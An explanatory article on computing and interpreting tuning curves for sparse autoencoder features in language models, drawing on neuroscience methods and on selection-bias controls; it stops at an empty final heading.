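# Measuring which values of a concept sparse autoencoder features respond to

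## Sparse autoencoders, concept values and tuning curves

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, often a language model, to break that activity into parts that people can interpret. Each part, called a feature, is a number that is zero on most inputs and positive on a few. For example, a feature might be positive only on text about the weather. Many concepts can take a range of values, such as temperature, the year, the day of the week and the position of a character in a line of text. A tuning curve, a tool from neuroscience, plots a feature's average activity against a concept's values to show which ones the feature responds to.

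### From activations to features

Each layer of a language model turns each token (a word or a piece of one) into a long list of numbers, called the activation vector. Single entries of that vector are poor units of analysis. For example, *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. One likely cause is superposition, in which a network represents more things than it has neurons by giving each thing its own direction, or weighted combination of neurons. This works as long as only a few of those things appear in any one input.

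A sparse autoencoder is meant to recover the directions. Its encoder multiplies an activation vector *x* by a matrix of weights, adds a bias and sets every negative result to zero. The result is the code, *f*(*x*), which contains one non-negative number for each feature, called the feature's activity. The code is usually much longer than *x*. Bricken and colleagues broke down the activity of 512 neurons with dictionaries (full sets of features) of 512 to 131,072 features. The decoder then rebuilds the vector. Each feature *i* has a fixed decoder direction *d*ᵢ, and the reconstruction *x̂* is a bias plus the sum of all the directions, each multiplied by the activity of its feature. Since activity is never negative, a feature cannot subtract its direction from the reconstruction.

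Training adjusts encoder and decoder together to make this loss small:

$$L(x) = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)$$

The left-hand term is the squared reconstruction error. The right-hand term is the sum of the code's entries, weighted by λ. It penalizes total activity on each input, which in practice keeps the number of active features small. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) points out that without this term, the autoencoder could reproduce its input without separating anything. The decoder directions all have length one, because otherwise training could avoid the penalty by shrinking the code and lengthening the directions to match. The loss doesn't penalize the number of features that a concept takes up in the dictionary, so using twenty features for one concept adds no direct penalty if only one or two of them are active at a time.

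The sum in the formula is an L1 penalty, which is one of several ways to keep a code sparse. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) trained five types of sparse autoencoder on the same language model. The L1 type penalizes total activity, as above. Instead of using a penalty, TopK keeps the *k* largest entries of the code for each input and sets the rest to zero. BatchTopK applies the same rule across a batch of inputs, so *k* becomes an average and some inputs may use more features than others. JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each feature and sets any activity below it to zero. Matryoshka uses BatchTopK's rule but nests the dictionary, so that in this study the first eighth, first quarter, first half and full set of features each had to reconstruct the input alone.

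These choices affect any later measurement of a feature. Shu and colleagues note that the L1 penalty systematically lowers the activity of features. A threshold or a top-*k* cut can delete the weak responses at the edges of a tuning curve.

### What top examples and labels leave out

The usual way to interpret a feature is to collect the inputs on which it is most active and have a person or a language model write a short label for them. This suits the definition in *Position* (2025), which argues for using sparse autoencoders to discover unknown concepts and calls a feature interpretable if its values correspond to the presence or absence of a single concept. A feature labeled "days of the week" may meet this definition, but the label doesn't show whether the feature is equally active on all seven days or strongly active on Friday and inactive on Sunday.

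Top examples come from the top of a feature's activity range, so a label based on them can miss values that activate the feature less strongly. Suppose a feature reaches an activity of 10 on the year 1969 and 6 on 1965. In a large enough body of text, the top twenty inputs will all contain 1969, and the label will mention only that year. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) measured this problem on more than 500 features. It tested each label on 100 inputs where the feature was inactive and 100 where it was active, ten from each tenth of its activity range. Labels written from top examples were more specific but less sensitive. They missed more of the inputs on which the feature was active, and the share they missed grew faster as the activity weakened.

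Top examples can also mislead outright. Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, studied neurons in BERT, an earlier language model. They first interpreted neuron 221 as relating to the meanings of song titles. But its top examples among 58,645 Wikipedia sentences had nothing to do with song titles, and those from a collection of books suggested a third interpretation. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) highlights their control, which compared BERT's own coordinates with random directions. Annotators found a pattern in 80% of the top-example sets for the coordinates, 82% of those for random directions, and 14% of random sets of sentences. A pattern among a coordinate's top examples was therefore no evidence that the coordinate was more meaningful than a random direction.

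*When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) reports a related problem with sparse autoencoder features, which ought to do better than these BERT coordinates. Some features seemed to represent coherent concepts but actually responded to particular words or tokens in particular contexts.

For a tuning curve, the researcher chooses the concept values beforehand and records the feature's activity at each one, including those where the feature is inactive. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) objects that top examples give only correlational explanations. Tuning curves have the same weakness, since they show when a feature is active but not what the model does with it.

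### Ordered, circular and unordered concepts

The meaning of a tuning curve's horizontal axis depends on the concept. Temperatures are ordered, so a feature active from thirty to fifty degrees covers a continuous range of temperatures.

The days of the week form a cycle, so a feature active on Saturday, Sunday and Monday has a single peak, even though a plot from Monday to Sunday splits it in two.

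Dog breeds have no inherent order, so a plot can list them in any sequence. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) give dog breed as an example of a concept that a model might represent with one entry per value, where one entry is on and the rest are off. One can count how many breeds a feature responds to, but its tuning curve has no width in the sense of a range, because no breed lies between two others.

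### Tuning curves and population codes in neuroscience

In neuroscience, a tuning curve plots a neuron's average firing rate against some parameter of the stimulus (Butts and Goldman, 2006, *Tuning Curves, Neuronal Variability, and Sensory Coding*). The classic parameter is the angle of a line. In *Receptive Fields of Single Neurones in the Cat's Striate Cortex*, Hubel and Wiesel (1959) projected spots and slits of light into the eyes of anaesthetised cats and recorded from cells in the visual cortex. One cell fired strongly when a narrow slit was vertical and not at all when it was horizontal. As they turned the slit towards the vertical, the cell began to respond, and its responses rose rapidly to a maximum.

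Light excited this cell in a central region and inhibited it on the two flanks. A vertical slit fell only on the excitatory region, while a horizontal one also reached the flanks. A small round spot in the centre produced only a weak response, so an experimenter who used only spots would have missed the cell's tuning to angle.

The choice of parameter matters as well. *Robust quantification of orientation selectivity and direction selectivity* shows a cell that responds to bars at 45 degrees, and more strongly when they move up and to the right than when they move down and to the left. A curve drawn against *Robust quantification of orientation selectivity and direction selectivity*|

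's first variable, orientation, would average the two directions of movement together.

Place cells extend the idea from angles to locations. Burgess (2014), in *The 2014 Nobel Prize in Physiology or Medicine*, describes them as cells in the hippocampus that fire at a high rate when an animal enters one small part of its surroundings and stay silent elsewhere. The initial study found that 8 of 76 cells responded to location. Head-direction cells respond similarly to a circular value, the direction the animal faces. Grid cells, in a neighbouring region, fire at many locations that form a regular triangular grid, so they have no single preferred location. Place cells also "remap" when the animal moves to a different environment, which means a cell may fire somewhere else or not at all, so a tuning curve may not hold outside the conditions in which it was measured.

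Place cells form a population code, in which many cells together indicate where the animal is at every moment, though no single cell can. Burgess recounts how Matt Wilson and Bruce McNaughton recorded enough place cells at once to reconstruct a rat's location accurately. According to *The Contribution of Spatially Tuned Brain Cells to Human Navigation Performance*, researchers generally assume that place cells jointly represent the entire surface of an environment. *Efficient sensory coding of multidimensional stimuli* explains the appeal of population codes by a trade-off in the width of a neuron's tuning curve. A neuron with a very broad curve responds to many values, but its activity changes so slowly between them that neighbouring values are hard to tell apart. A neuron with a very narrow curve identifies one value with high certainty but provides little information about most others.

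The cricket encodes wind direction with four neurons. *Biases in neural population codes with a few active neurons* (Keemink and van Rossum, 2025) models them with preferred directions 90 degrees apart. When the tuning curves are roughly as wide as the cricket's, two neurons are active for most directions, and their relative activity determines the angle. If the curves are so narrow that only one neuron is active near its preferred direction, the code becomes ambiguous there, because wind from ten degrees to either side drives that neuron equally. Overlap between neighbouring curves removes this ambiguity, so overlap alone does not mean the code is wasteful.

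The stimulus a neuron encodes best depends on the noise in its responses and may not be the one at its peak. Butts and Goldman showed this for a typical bell-shaped tuning curve by calculating how much information the responses give about each stimulus. With little noise, the best-encoded stimuli were 37 degrees to either side of the peak, close to the steepest part of the curve, where a small change in the stimulus changes firing the most. With four times the noise, the best-encoded stimulus was the one at the peak. Noise here includes aspects of the stimulus that the plotted parameter leaves out. Sparse autoencoder features have plenty of this noise, since the same day or year occurs in many different sentences. *How Behavioral Constraints May Determine Optimal Sensory Representations* (Salinas, 2006) distinguishes single-peaked curves from monotonic ones, which rise or fall across the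 whole range and so have no interior peak.

### The days of the week on a circle

Engels and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to find activations in the language models GPT-2 and Mistral 7B that lie on a circle, with the days of the week in calendar order. The circle is a concept manifold, a curved, low-dimensional shape that activations trace as the value of a concept changes. Bhalla and colleagues concede that the word "manifold" is partly convention and "partly hope", because nobody has established that real activations meet the strict mathematical definition.

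A circle lies in a plane, so a few features could represent it. Suppose four features have decoder directions that point north, east, south and west from its centre. Reconstructing a day that sits at north-east, at distance one, then takes two active features at about 0.71 each, which adds 1.41 to the L1 penalty. A single feature that points straight at that day would add only 1. Seven features, one per day, can therefore reconstruct all the days at a lower penalty than four, and the loss has no term that penalises the extra three. Engels and colleagues argue more generally that a dictionary is likely to learn many features that span the same circle, because the sparsity penalty discourages solutions that need two features at once.

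In tiling, many features together represent a concept manifold, and each responds to one part of it. Bhalla and colleagues contrast this with capture, in which a small, fixed group of features represents the entire manifold.

Feature splitting is a related idea that doesn't require a concept's values to lie on a circle or line. A small dictionary might have one feature that is active on the name of any day, while a larger dictionary might have one feature for the weekend and another for working days, or a separate feature for each day. A feature for dogs can likewise split into features for breeds, even though breeds have no such geometric arrangement. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) offers indirect evidence from image classes such as the tench, a fish. In sparse autoencoders with few active features, requiring several features to be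 active at once typically made a class harder to pick out. The paper's proposed explanation is that each feature covers a different part of the class.

Redundancy means that several features respond to the same concept values on the same inputs. Tuning curves can't show whether the inputs are the same, because they average over context. For example, two features may have identical tuning curves that peak on Tuesday. They are redundant if both are active whenever the word occurs. But one may be active on Tuesdays in timetables and the other on Tuesdays in news reports, in which case they split Tuesday by a second concept, context. Telling these cases apart requires comparing the features' activity on individual inputs.

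The circle of days may not represent continuous time. Engels and colleagues found that times early in a day shift the activation towards the previous day and late times towards the next, which would fit a ring that represents continuous time. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested this mainly in Llama 3.1 8B, another language model. They fitted a smooth closed curve through the average activations for the seven days and moved an early-layer activation along it in equal steps. The model's output barely changed near each day and changed rapidly between days. Clock times shifted activations around the ring by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days lay 44 to 60 degrees apart, and phrases such as "very rainy" produced shifts of similar size. Moving an activation along the ring had almost no effect on the hour the model predicted. In ordinary web text, the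 activations also formed seven clusters, with the arcs between them empty.

Bhalla and colleagues had seen the model's answers change smoothly when they moved activations from one day to the next, but they intervened at layer 19. Gupta and colleagues also found a smoother response when they intervened late in the network, so depth may explain part of the difference. If the early layers hold seven separate states, a dictionary with one feature per day divides the circle exactly where the model does, whereas temperature has no obvious natural number of features.

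## How a tuning curve is computed and read

To draw a tuning curve, a researcher collects inputs with known concept values, runs them through the language model and the sparse autoencoder, and averages each feature's activity at each value. Choosing the inputs is the difficult part, because the average is also affected by anything else that changes along with the value.

### Building the inputs

The simplest inputs come from a template, a sentence with a slot for the value. Bhalla and colleagues put numbers into "Today it's … degrees Fahrenheit outside" to make 150 prompts about temperature, and into "They are … years old" to make 99 about age. Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, used "The number is n" for n from 1 to 40. The rest of the sentence stays the same, so any change in a feature's activity comes from the number.

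A feature that peaks at 17 might respond to the digits rather than the quantity, so Wu and colleagues also spelled the numbers out as words and compared the two curves. The surrounding sentence can also affect the curve. With one prompt per value, each point is a single measurement, and a feature that responds to temperatures only in weather forecasts may not activate on any of the prompts. Bhalla and colleagues used 420 prompts for the days of the week and varied the time of day as well. That gives 60 prompts per day if they are divided equally, so the average for Tuesday doesn't depend on one sentence.

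Other concepts can't be varied by filling a slot in a template. For formality, Bhalla and colleagues used 1,000 examples from an existing dataset with formality labels. For sentence length, they used 5,000 examples from WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Natural text covers contexts that a template leaves out, but the context also changes with the value. Suppose most passages mentioning 1944 are about war. A feature for war would then have a tuning curve over years with a clear peak at 1944, even if it did not respond to the number itself.

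Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, combined natural text with a value that they controlled. They studied how Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku tracks the number of characters since the last line break. They removed all the line breaks from a body of prose and inserted new ones so that no line exceeded a set width, for widths from 15 to 150 characters in steps of five. A word's position in its line then has little to do with its meaning, but it still depends on the line's width. A 120th character exists only in lines at least 120 characters wide, so the average at 120 comes only from wide lines, while the average at 10 comes from lines of every width.

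### Choosing the token and layer

A tuning curve needs one activation vector per input, so the researcher has to choose a token and a layer. The token has to be the value itself or come after it, because in these models the vector at each token reflects only the text up to that point. Bhalla and colleagues used the last token. In the temperature template, that token is "outside" in every prompt, so a feature tuned to temperature there must rely on information the model has carried forward from the number. Wu and colleagues used the token of the digits, where the vector reflects both the quantity and how it is written. The same feature can be tuned at one of these positions and inactive at the other.

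Researchers train most sparse autoencoders on a single layer, so choosing an autoencoder usually determines the layer too. Bhalla and colleagues used sparse autoencoders trained on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B. Gurnee and colleagues used a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that learns one dictionary for several layers, and found their character-count features in layers one and two. Flat curves at one layer therefore don't show that the model lacks the concept at another.

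The researcher then applies the trained encoder to each vector, after repeating any rescaling used in training. Bhalla and colleagues, for instance, divided activations by their average length before training. Without the same division, the vectors would be too long or too short for the encoder's biases and thresholds, and weak responses at the edges of a curve could appear or vanish.

### Averaging, bins and scale

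Write *z*ⱼ(*x*) for the activity of feature *j* on input *x*, which is entry *j* of the code *f*(*x*). If *X*ᵥ is the set of inputs with concept value *v*, the tuning curve is

$$T_j(v) = \frac{1}{|X_v|} \sum_{x \in X_v} z_j(x) = p_j(v)\, m_j(v)$$

Here *p*ⱼ(*v*) is the firing rate, the share of those inputs on which the feature is active, and *m*ⱼ(*v*) is its mean activity on the inputs where it is active. (In neuroscience, a firing rate is the number of electrical pulses per second.) The average has to include the zeros, because leaving them out gives *m*ⱼ(*v*), which can be high at a value where the feature almost never fires.

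Features that behave differently can have the same height at a point on the tuning curve. A feature with an average activity of 1 on Tuesday inputs may have an activity of 1 on all of them, or 10 on a tenth of them and 0 on the rest. In the second case, the feature probably responds to something more specific than Tuesday. *Sparse autoencoders reveal selective remapping of visual concepts during adaptation* (2024) reports how often a feature fires separately from its mean activation, but over a whole set of images rather than for each value of a concept.

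Estimating the average activity of a feature that fires rarely also takes more inputs. In the Tuesday example, the feature with an activity of 10 on a tenth of the inputs has a standard deviation of 3. With 60 inputs, the standard error of its average is about 0.39, which is large compared with an average of 1. Reducing the error to 0.1 would take 900 inputs.

When a concept has many values, or few inputs at each, the researcher can group neighbouring values into bins. Wide bins give steadier averages but can hide real structure. Bhalla and colleagues found features that respond to the last digit of a year and so activate once every ten years. If each bin covered a decade, every bin would contain exactly one such year, and the curve would be flat.

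Smoothing a finished curve has a similar effect. Tripp (2016), in *Similarities and differences between stimulus tuning in the inferotemporal visual cortex*, compared units in image-recognition networks with neurons in a brain area involved in recognising objects, and averaged groups of three or four neighbouring points to make the plotted curves easier to tell apart. A moving average over three points would turn a curve of (0, 0, 4, 0, 0) into (0, 1.33, 1.33, 1.33, 0), with a peak three times as wide and a third as high.

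Features also differ in scale, so researchers often normalise their activity before comparing curves. Gurnee and colleagues divided each feature's activity by its maximum. This makes the shapes easy to compare but hides differences in height. If every curve is divided by its own peak, one that peaks at 0.05 looks as strong as one that peaks at 20. Tripp avoided this problem in several plots by including only units with a peak response above 2.

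The height of a normalized tuning curve depends on which maximum the researcher divides by. A curve divided by its own peak always reaches 1, but one divided by the feature's highest activity on any single input can stay well below 1. This happens when the feature fires on only some inputs at its preferred value, so a low curve suggests that something besides the value affects the feature.

Finally, researchers have to choose which features to plot. Gurnee and colleagues averaged the activation of each of the ten million features in their dictionary by character count, and presented ten that had smooth profiles and large differences between counts. Those ten curves are smooth partly because they were chosen for it. Wu and colleagues guard against such selection effects by choosing units on one part of the data and measuring them on another.

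### Summary measures

The **preferred value** is the value at which the curve peaks. Neuroscientists have long used it as a label. Butts and Goldman give the example of columns of cells in the visual cortex, which are usually named after the line angle that excites them most. The preferred value doesn't show how much higher the peak is than the rest of the curve. A curve of (5, 5, 5, 6, 5, 5) over the values 1 to 6 has a preferred value of 4, although the feature responds almost equally to all six. The preferred value also doesn't show whether the curve has other peaks. When Tripp showed rotated objects to the image networks, most units had several peaks, whereas neurons typically have one.

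Neuroscientists usually measure **tuning width** as the range of values over which the curve stays above half its peak. For object size, Tripp divided the largest size in that range by the smallest and expressed the ratio in octaves, or doublings. The most common width was about one octave in AlexNet, one of the networks, and 1.5 octaves in the neurons. A ratio suits concepts where a step from 10 to 20 is comparable to one from 100 to 200. If the curve is still above half its peak at the last value tested, the true width may be larger than measured. For angles and other circular concepts, a circular selectivity index avoids an arbitrary end point, and shuffling the labels shows how high the index gets by chance.

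**Share of variance explained.** This compares the variation between values with all the variation in the feature's activity:

$$\eta_j^2 = \frac{\mathrm{Var}_v\,[T_j(v)]}{\mathrm{Var}_x\,[z_j(x)]}$$

The variance in the numerator weights each value by its number of inputs. The ratio is a standard statistic for grouped data, and Gurnee and colleagues used its numerator, the between-count variance, to find their features. The rest of the variance comes from differences between inputs that share a value. These differences are due to the other contents of the input, because a language model and its encoder give the same activity each time they process the same text. A neuron, by contrast, may respond differently to two showings of the same image.

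This measure can mislead in two ways. With one prompt per value, the feature's activity can't vary within a value, so the share is automatically 100%. The share can also be low for a perfectly selective feature. For example, a feature might fire only on Tuesday, on a tenth of the Tuesday inputs and always with an activity of 10. If the seven days are equally common, the day explains only about 9% of the feature's variance, because most of the variation is among the Tuesday inputs.

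**Effective number of values.** Divide the curve by its sum, so that its entries *q*ⱼ(*v*) add up to 1, and take the exponential of their entropy:

$$N_j = \exp\Big(-\sum_v q_j(v) \ln q_j(v)\Big), \qquad q_j(v) = \frac{T_j(v)}{\sum_u T_j(u)}$$

A feature that responds equally to three values has an effective number of 3. Weaker responses count for less, so the result need not be a whole number. Ecologists use the same formula to count species when some are rarer than others. *Sparse autoencoders reveal selective remapping of visual concepts during adaptation* uses the entropy itself, computed over image labels, to measure how many labels activate a feature. Both measures ignore the order of the values, so they suit concepts with no natural order, such as dog breeds. For ordered values, they give (3, 3, 3, 0, 0, 0) and (3, 0, 3, 0, 3, 0) the same score, even though only the first covers a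 continuous range.

**Coverage** at a given value is the number of features whose curves exceed a threshold there, such as half of each feature's peak. It can reveal parts of the concept that no feature covers. Bhalla and colleagues use two related measures for whole concept manifolds. Support size is the number of features that take part anywhere on the manifold, and receptive field spread is how much of the manifold a typical feature covers.

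**Cosine overlap.** This measures how similar two curves are in shape:

$$O_{ij} = \frac{\sum_v T_i(v)\, T_j(v)}{\sqrt{\sum_v T_i(v)^2}\, \sqrt{\sum_v T_j(v)^2}}$$

The cosine overlap of two tuning curves is 1 when they differ only in height and 0 when no value activates both features. The measure comes from neuroscience, where *Efficient coding in biophysically realistic excitatory-inhibitory spiking networks* uses it to compare the tuning of two simulated neurons. A common alternative, correlation, subtracts each curve's mean first, so it changes when the researcher adds values to which neither feature responds. For example, two features that each respond to one different value have a correlation of −0.2 if the concept has six values and almost zero if it has sixty, but their cosine overlap is zero in both cases.

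Papers on sparse autoencoders often report another cosine, between two features' decoder directions. It compares what the features add to the reconstruction, whereas the overlap of their tuning curves compares when they are active, so either can be high while the other is low.

### An example with six values

Suppose a concept has six ordered values, equally common in the data, and a dictionary has five features that respond to the concept. The table shows each feature's average activity at each value, and the bottom row shows its coverage at half peak.

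| Feature | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Preferred value | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1, 2 and 3 tie | 3 |
| f2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| f3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| f4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 6 | 1 |
| f5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3.8 | 0.2 | 0 | 4 | 1.22 |
| Coverage | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | | |

One feature, f1, covers values 1 to 3. Its average activity is the same at all three, so these curves do not distinguish them. Features f2, f3 and f4 each respond to a different value from 4 to 6. The dictionary thus divides values 4 to 6 more finely than values 1 to 3, which looks like feature splitting.

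This is feature splitting only if a single broader feature could represent values 4 to 6, which the curves can't establish. One way to check is to train a smaller dictionary and look for a feature with a curve like (0, 0, 0, 4, 4, 4). Another is to compare the decoder directions of f2, f3 and f4. If they are nearly parallel, one feature could reconstruct most of what the three contribute, but if they are perpendicular, one feature could not replace all three without a large error, because each adds something quite different to the reconstruction.

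Value 4 has a coverage of 2 because f5 also responds to it. The effective number of f5 is 1.22, since 95% of its curve lies at value 4 and 5% at value 5. Its overlap is 3.8 / √(3.8² + 0.2²), or about 0.999, with f2 and about 0.05 with f3. By these measures f5 is nearly a copy of f2, so value 4 seems to have a redundant feature.

The coverage at value 5 depends on the threshold. With the threshold at half peak, f5 counts only if its activity reaches 1.9, and its activity at value 5 is 0.2. If any activity above zero counted, value 5 would also have a coverage of 2.

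### Redundancy or a second variable

f2 and f5 could have these curves without ever being active on the same input, so they may not be near-copies. Suppose 100 inputs have value 4, 50 from timetables and 50 from news reports. The next table shows three ways the two features could behave on them.

| Case | f2, timetables | f2, news | f5, timetables | f5, news | Inputs with both active |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
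| Redundant everywhere | 4 | 4 | 3.8 | 3.8 | 100 |
| Redundant in timetables | 8 | 0 | 7.6 | 0 | 50 |
| Split by context | 8 | 0 | 0 | 7.6 | 0 |

In every row, f2 averages 4 and f5 averages 3.8. The small response of f5 at value 5 can likewise be 0.2 on all inputs or 0.4 on half of them. All three cases therefore have the same tuning curves, preferred values, widths, effective numbers, coverage and overlap.

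The variance explained is a partial check. If f2 has an activity of 4 on every input with value 4 and zero elsewhere, the value explains all of its variance. If f2 instead has an activity of 8 on half of those inputs and zero elsewhere, the value explains only 45%. But that figure is the same whether f5 is active on the same half or the other half, and no statistic computed from one feature at a time can distinguish these two cases.

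*When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* compared five features from one sparse autoencoder, all broadly about coffee. It recorded their activity on categories of phrases chosen to fit the five features' descriptions, divided each feature's activity by its maximum, and added up the results within each category. All five features were active across the categories, and the totals did not distinguish them. The paper suggests that the features belong to one cluster that had split. These totals don't show whether the five features were active on the same phrases within a category, or whether something other than the chosen categories separated them.

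A researcher can tell redundancy from splitting by measuring co-activation, the number of inputs with the same value on which both features are active. In the example, this count is 100 or 50 for the redundant pairs and 0 for the split pair. The Jaccard index divides the count by the number of inputs on which at least one of the two features is active, which gives 1 for both redundant pairs and 0 for the split pair. Two unrelated features, each active on a random half of 100 inputs, would both be active on about 25, for a Jaccard index of about a third.

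Rare features require a larger sample. If f2 and f5 were each active on only 10 of the 100 inputs, they would both be active on about one input by chance, so finding no such input would be weak evidence that one tends to be inactive when the other is active.

Neuroscientists draw the same distinction with two correlations. *Correlated structure of neuronal firing in macaque visual cortex limits information* defines signal correlation as the correlation between two neurons' tuning curves. Noise correlation is the correlation between their responses from trial to trial while the stimulus stays fixed. To combine trials with different stimuli, the paper standardises each neuron's responses within each stimulus. *Visual information is broadcast among cortical areas in discrete channels* instead subtracts the neuron's mean response to each stimulus, which for features amounts to

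$$r_{ij} = \mathrm{corr}_x\big(z_i(x) - T_i(v_x),\; z_j(x) - T_j(v_x)\big)$$

where *v*ₓ is the concept value of input *x*. Among the inputs with value 4, this correlation is +1 if f2 and f5 are both active only in timetables, and −1 if they split the contexts. If both have constant activity, it is undefined, because there is nothing left to correlate.

The correlation between two sparse features is only weakly negative even when they are never active on the same input. If each is active on a tenth of the inputs, for example, the correlation is about −0.11. The number of inputs on which both are active is therefore easier to interpret.

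*Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) describes a real pair of this kind. It uses the term "feature sharding" for features that have nearly the same decoder direction but different encoders, and are active on complementary inputs. For example, a sparse autoencoder might replace one colour feature with several that each respond to colour in a particular context, such as a certain grammatical role. In the measured pair, one feature was active 316 times and the other 57 times, but they were active together only 7 times, a Jaccard index of 0.019. The two specialised in determiners (words such as "the" and "this") in different contexts, although they had similar effects on the model.

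The paper's main measure of redundancy is a decoder cosine of at least 0.7, so a pair like this can count as redundant by direction even though its activity shows a division of labour. Each feature is mostly active without the other, but the low Jaccard index doesn't prove that they avoid each other. In a sample of 100,000 tokens, for instance, two unrelated features this rare would be active together about 0.18 times, so 7 times would be far more than chance. The comparison should therefore use inputs that share a concept value.

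**Two-variable curves.** Co-activation can reveal that some second variable separates two features, but it doesn't identify the variable. If the researcher has a candidate, the next step is to average over inputs that share both a concept value *v* and a value *w* of the second variable:

$$T_j(v, w) = \frac{1}{|X_{v,w}|} \sum_{x \in X_{v,w}} z_j(x)$$

At value 4, the split version of f2 averages 8 in timetables and 0 in news reports, while f5 averages 0 and 7.6, so the curves that looked identical no longer overlap.

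Gurnee and colleagues found three character-count features that all responded from about the 20th to the 45th character of a line, so averages by character count alone would give them similar ranges. When the researchers also separated the lines by width, one feature was active at every width, another responded more strongly to wide lines, and the third was most active close to the end of the line. The features are split along a second variable but remain partly redundant, since the one active at every width shares inputs with the other two.

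A second variable can also change a feature's tuning curve without switching the feature on or off. *Unsupervised approach to decomposing neural tuning variability* lists four such effects that neuroscientists have observed in neurons: other factors can multiply the tuning curve, add to it, shift its peak or change its width. Averaging across contexts is especially misleading when the peak shifts. If a feature prefers value 3 in timetables and value 5 in news reports, its averaged curve has two peaks, although its curve in each context has only one. Tripp found a related problem in the image networks, where few units had a clear preferred size that held for every shape, so a preferred size measured with one shape was a poor guide to the others.

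Two-variable curves need far more data, because every combination of values requires its own inputs. Bhalla and colleagues used 420 prompts about days. If each of the seven days were paired with the same 60 times, there would be only one prompt per combination. The researcher also has to guess the right variable. If timetables and news reports differ in length as well as topic, a plot by length would show a split even if f2 and f5 responded only to topic.

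If two features are active on all the same inputs but have different decoder directions, the reconstruction may depend on both. Deleting one and measuring how much the reconstruction worsens tests this directly. Butts and Goldman ran a similar test on a model of the cricket's four wind-sensitive neurons, removing one and calculating how much information the group lost. At low noise, the loss was small for winds from the removed neuron's preferred direction, because its neighbours already supplied most of the information, and largest near the steepest parts of its tuning curve.

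## Number magnitude in 17 language models: how selecting units shapes the curves

A sparse autoencoder can have tens of thousands of features, but researchers plot only a few. Bhalla and colleagues trained dictionaries of roughly 33,000 and 66,000 features on Llama 3.1 8B and plotted the top ten features for the concept of years. The rule for choosing those ten affects which curves appear in the plot.

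Wu and colleagues studied this effect for numbers in 17 language models from five families, with 0.6 to 72 billion parameters. They measured neurons in the models' MLP layers, which process each token's vector separately, rather than sparse autoencoder features. Unlike a feature's activation, an MLP neuron's activation can be negative and is rarely exactly zero, so the mix of curve shapes they found may not hold for features. But choosing a few units from thousands causes the same problems for both.

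### Choosing on one half of the data

The best of many candidates usually looks better than it is. Suppose the activity of 65,536 features is independent, normally distributed noise, and a researcher correlates each feature's activity with the numbers 1 to 40. Most correlations will be smaller than 0.2, but the largest will be around 0.6. With only ten numbers, the largest will be about 0.95.

Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues, in *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*, produced entire tuning curves by selection alone. They gave 500 simulated channels random responses to seven conditions and matched each channel to one of seven curves, each peaking at a different condition. When they averaged the channels matched to the same curve, the averages showed strong, statistically significant tuning, although the data were noise. Averaging the same groups of channels on fresh data would have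 shown no tuning.

Choosing units on one part of the data and plotting them on another prevents this, but only if the data is split first. In a second demonstration, Kriegeskorte and colleagues selected locations in brain scans using all the data, then divided the scans into training and test halves. A decoder trained on the first half seemed to identify a person's task and the type of object they saw with over 90% accuracy, where chance was 50%. It did about as well on random numbers. When they selected locations without the test data, accuracy on the random numbers fell to chance. On the real scans, it fell to chance for the task but stayed at about 75% for the object.

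For a language model, the two parts must contain different inputs, not repeated runs of the same ones.

Wu and colleagues applied such a split to their prompts for the numbers 1 to 40. They used some of the values to pick the neuron whose activity had the strongest linear correlation with the number, then measured that neuron's correlation on the remaining values. Over five random splits, the chosen neuron's held-out correlation was 0.68 to 0.98, depending on the model, so at least some neurons in every model track number well.

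Their results for other concepts, such as Paris, show how much an unsplit analysis can exaggerate. The measure was d′ (pronounced "d prime"), the gap between a unit's average activity on two kinds of input, relative to the spread within each kind:

$$d' = \frac{\mu_1 - \mu_2}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}(\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2)}}$$

Here μ₁ and σ₁² are the mean and variance of activity on inputs with the concept, and μ₂ and σ₂² are the same for inputs without it. *A neuronal code for object representation and memory in the human amygdala* uses the same formula to compare a neuron's responses to its most and least preferred types of object. In one representative language model, the most selective neurons had a d′ of about 6 on the data that Wu and colleagues used to choose them, and about 2 on new data. If activity is normally distributed with the same variance with and without the concept, a cutoff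 halfway between the two means misclassifies about 0.1% of inputs at a d′ of 6 and 16% at a d′ of 2. Several concepts scored below the pseudo-concepts used as a control.

Kadipasaoglu, Conner and colleagues (2017) avoided this inflation in *Network dynamics of human face perception*, which used recordings from the human brain. They chose electrodes that responded to faces by calculating d′ on even-numbered trials, then used odd-numbered trials to measure when those responses began.

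Shuffling the labels shows how high a score can get by chance, whether the concept is number or the orientation of a line. The researcher randomly reassigns the numbers to the inputs, repeats the whole analysis, including the choice of the best feature, and records that feature's score. After many repetitions, the real score should exceed nearly all the shuffled ones. If the researcher instead compares the best real feature with the average feature under shuffled labels, almost any large dictionary will pass. Shuffling also can't separate number from things that vary with it. Small numbers are more common in text, so a feature that responds to common tokens could pass.

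### Ranking by a line or by a curve

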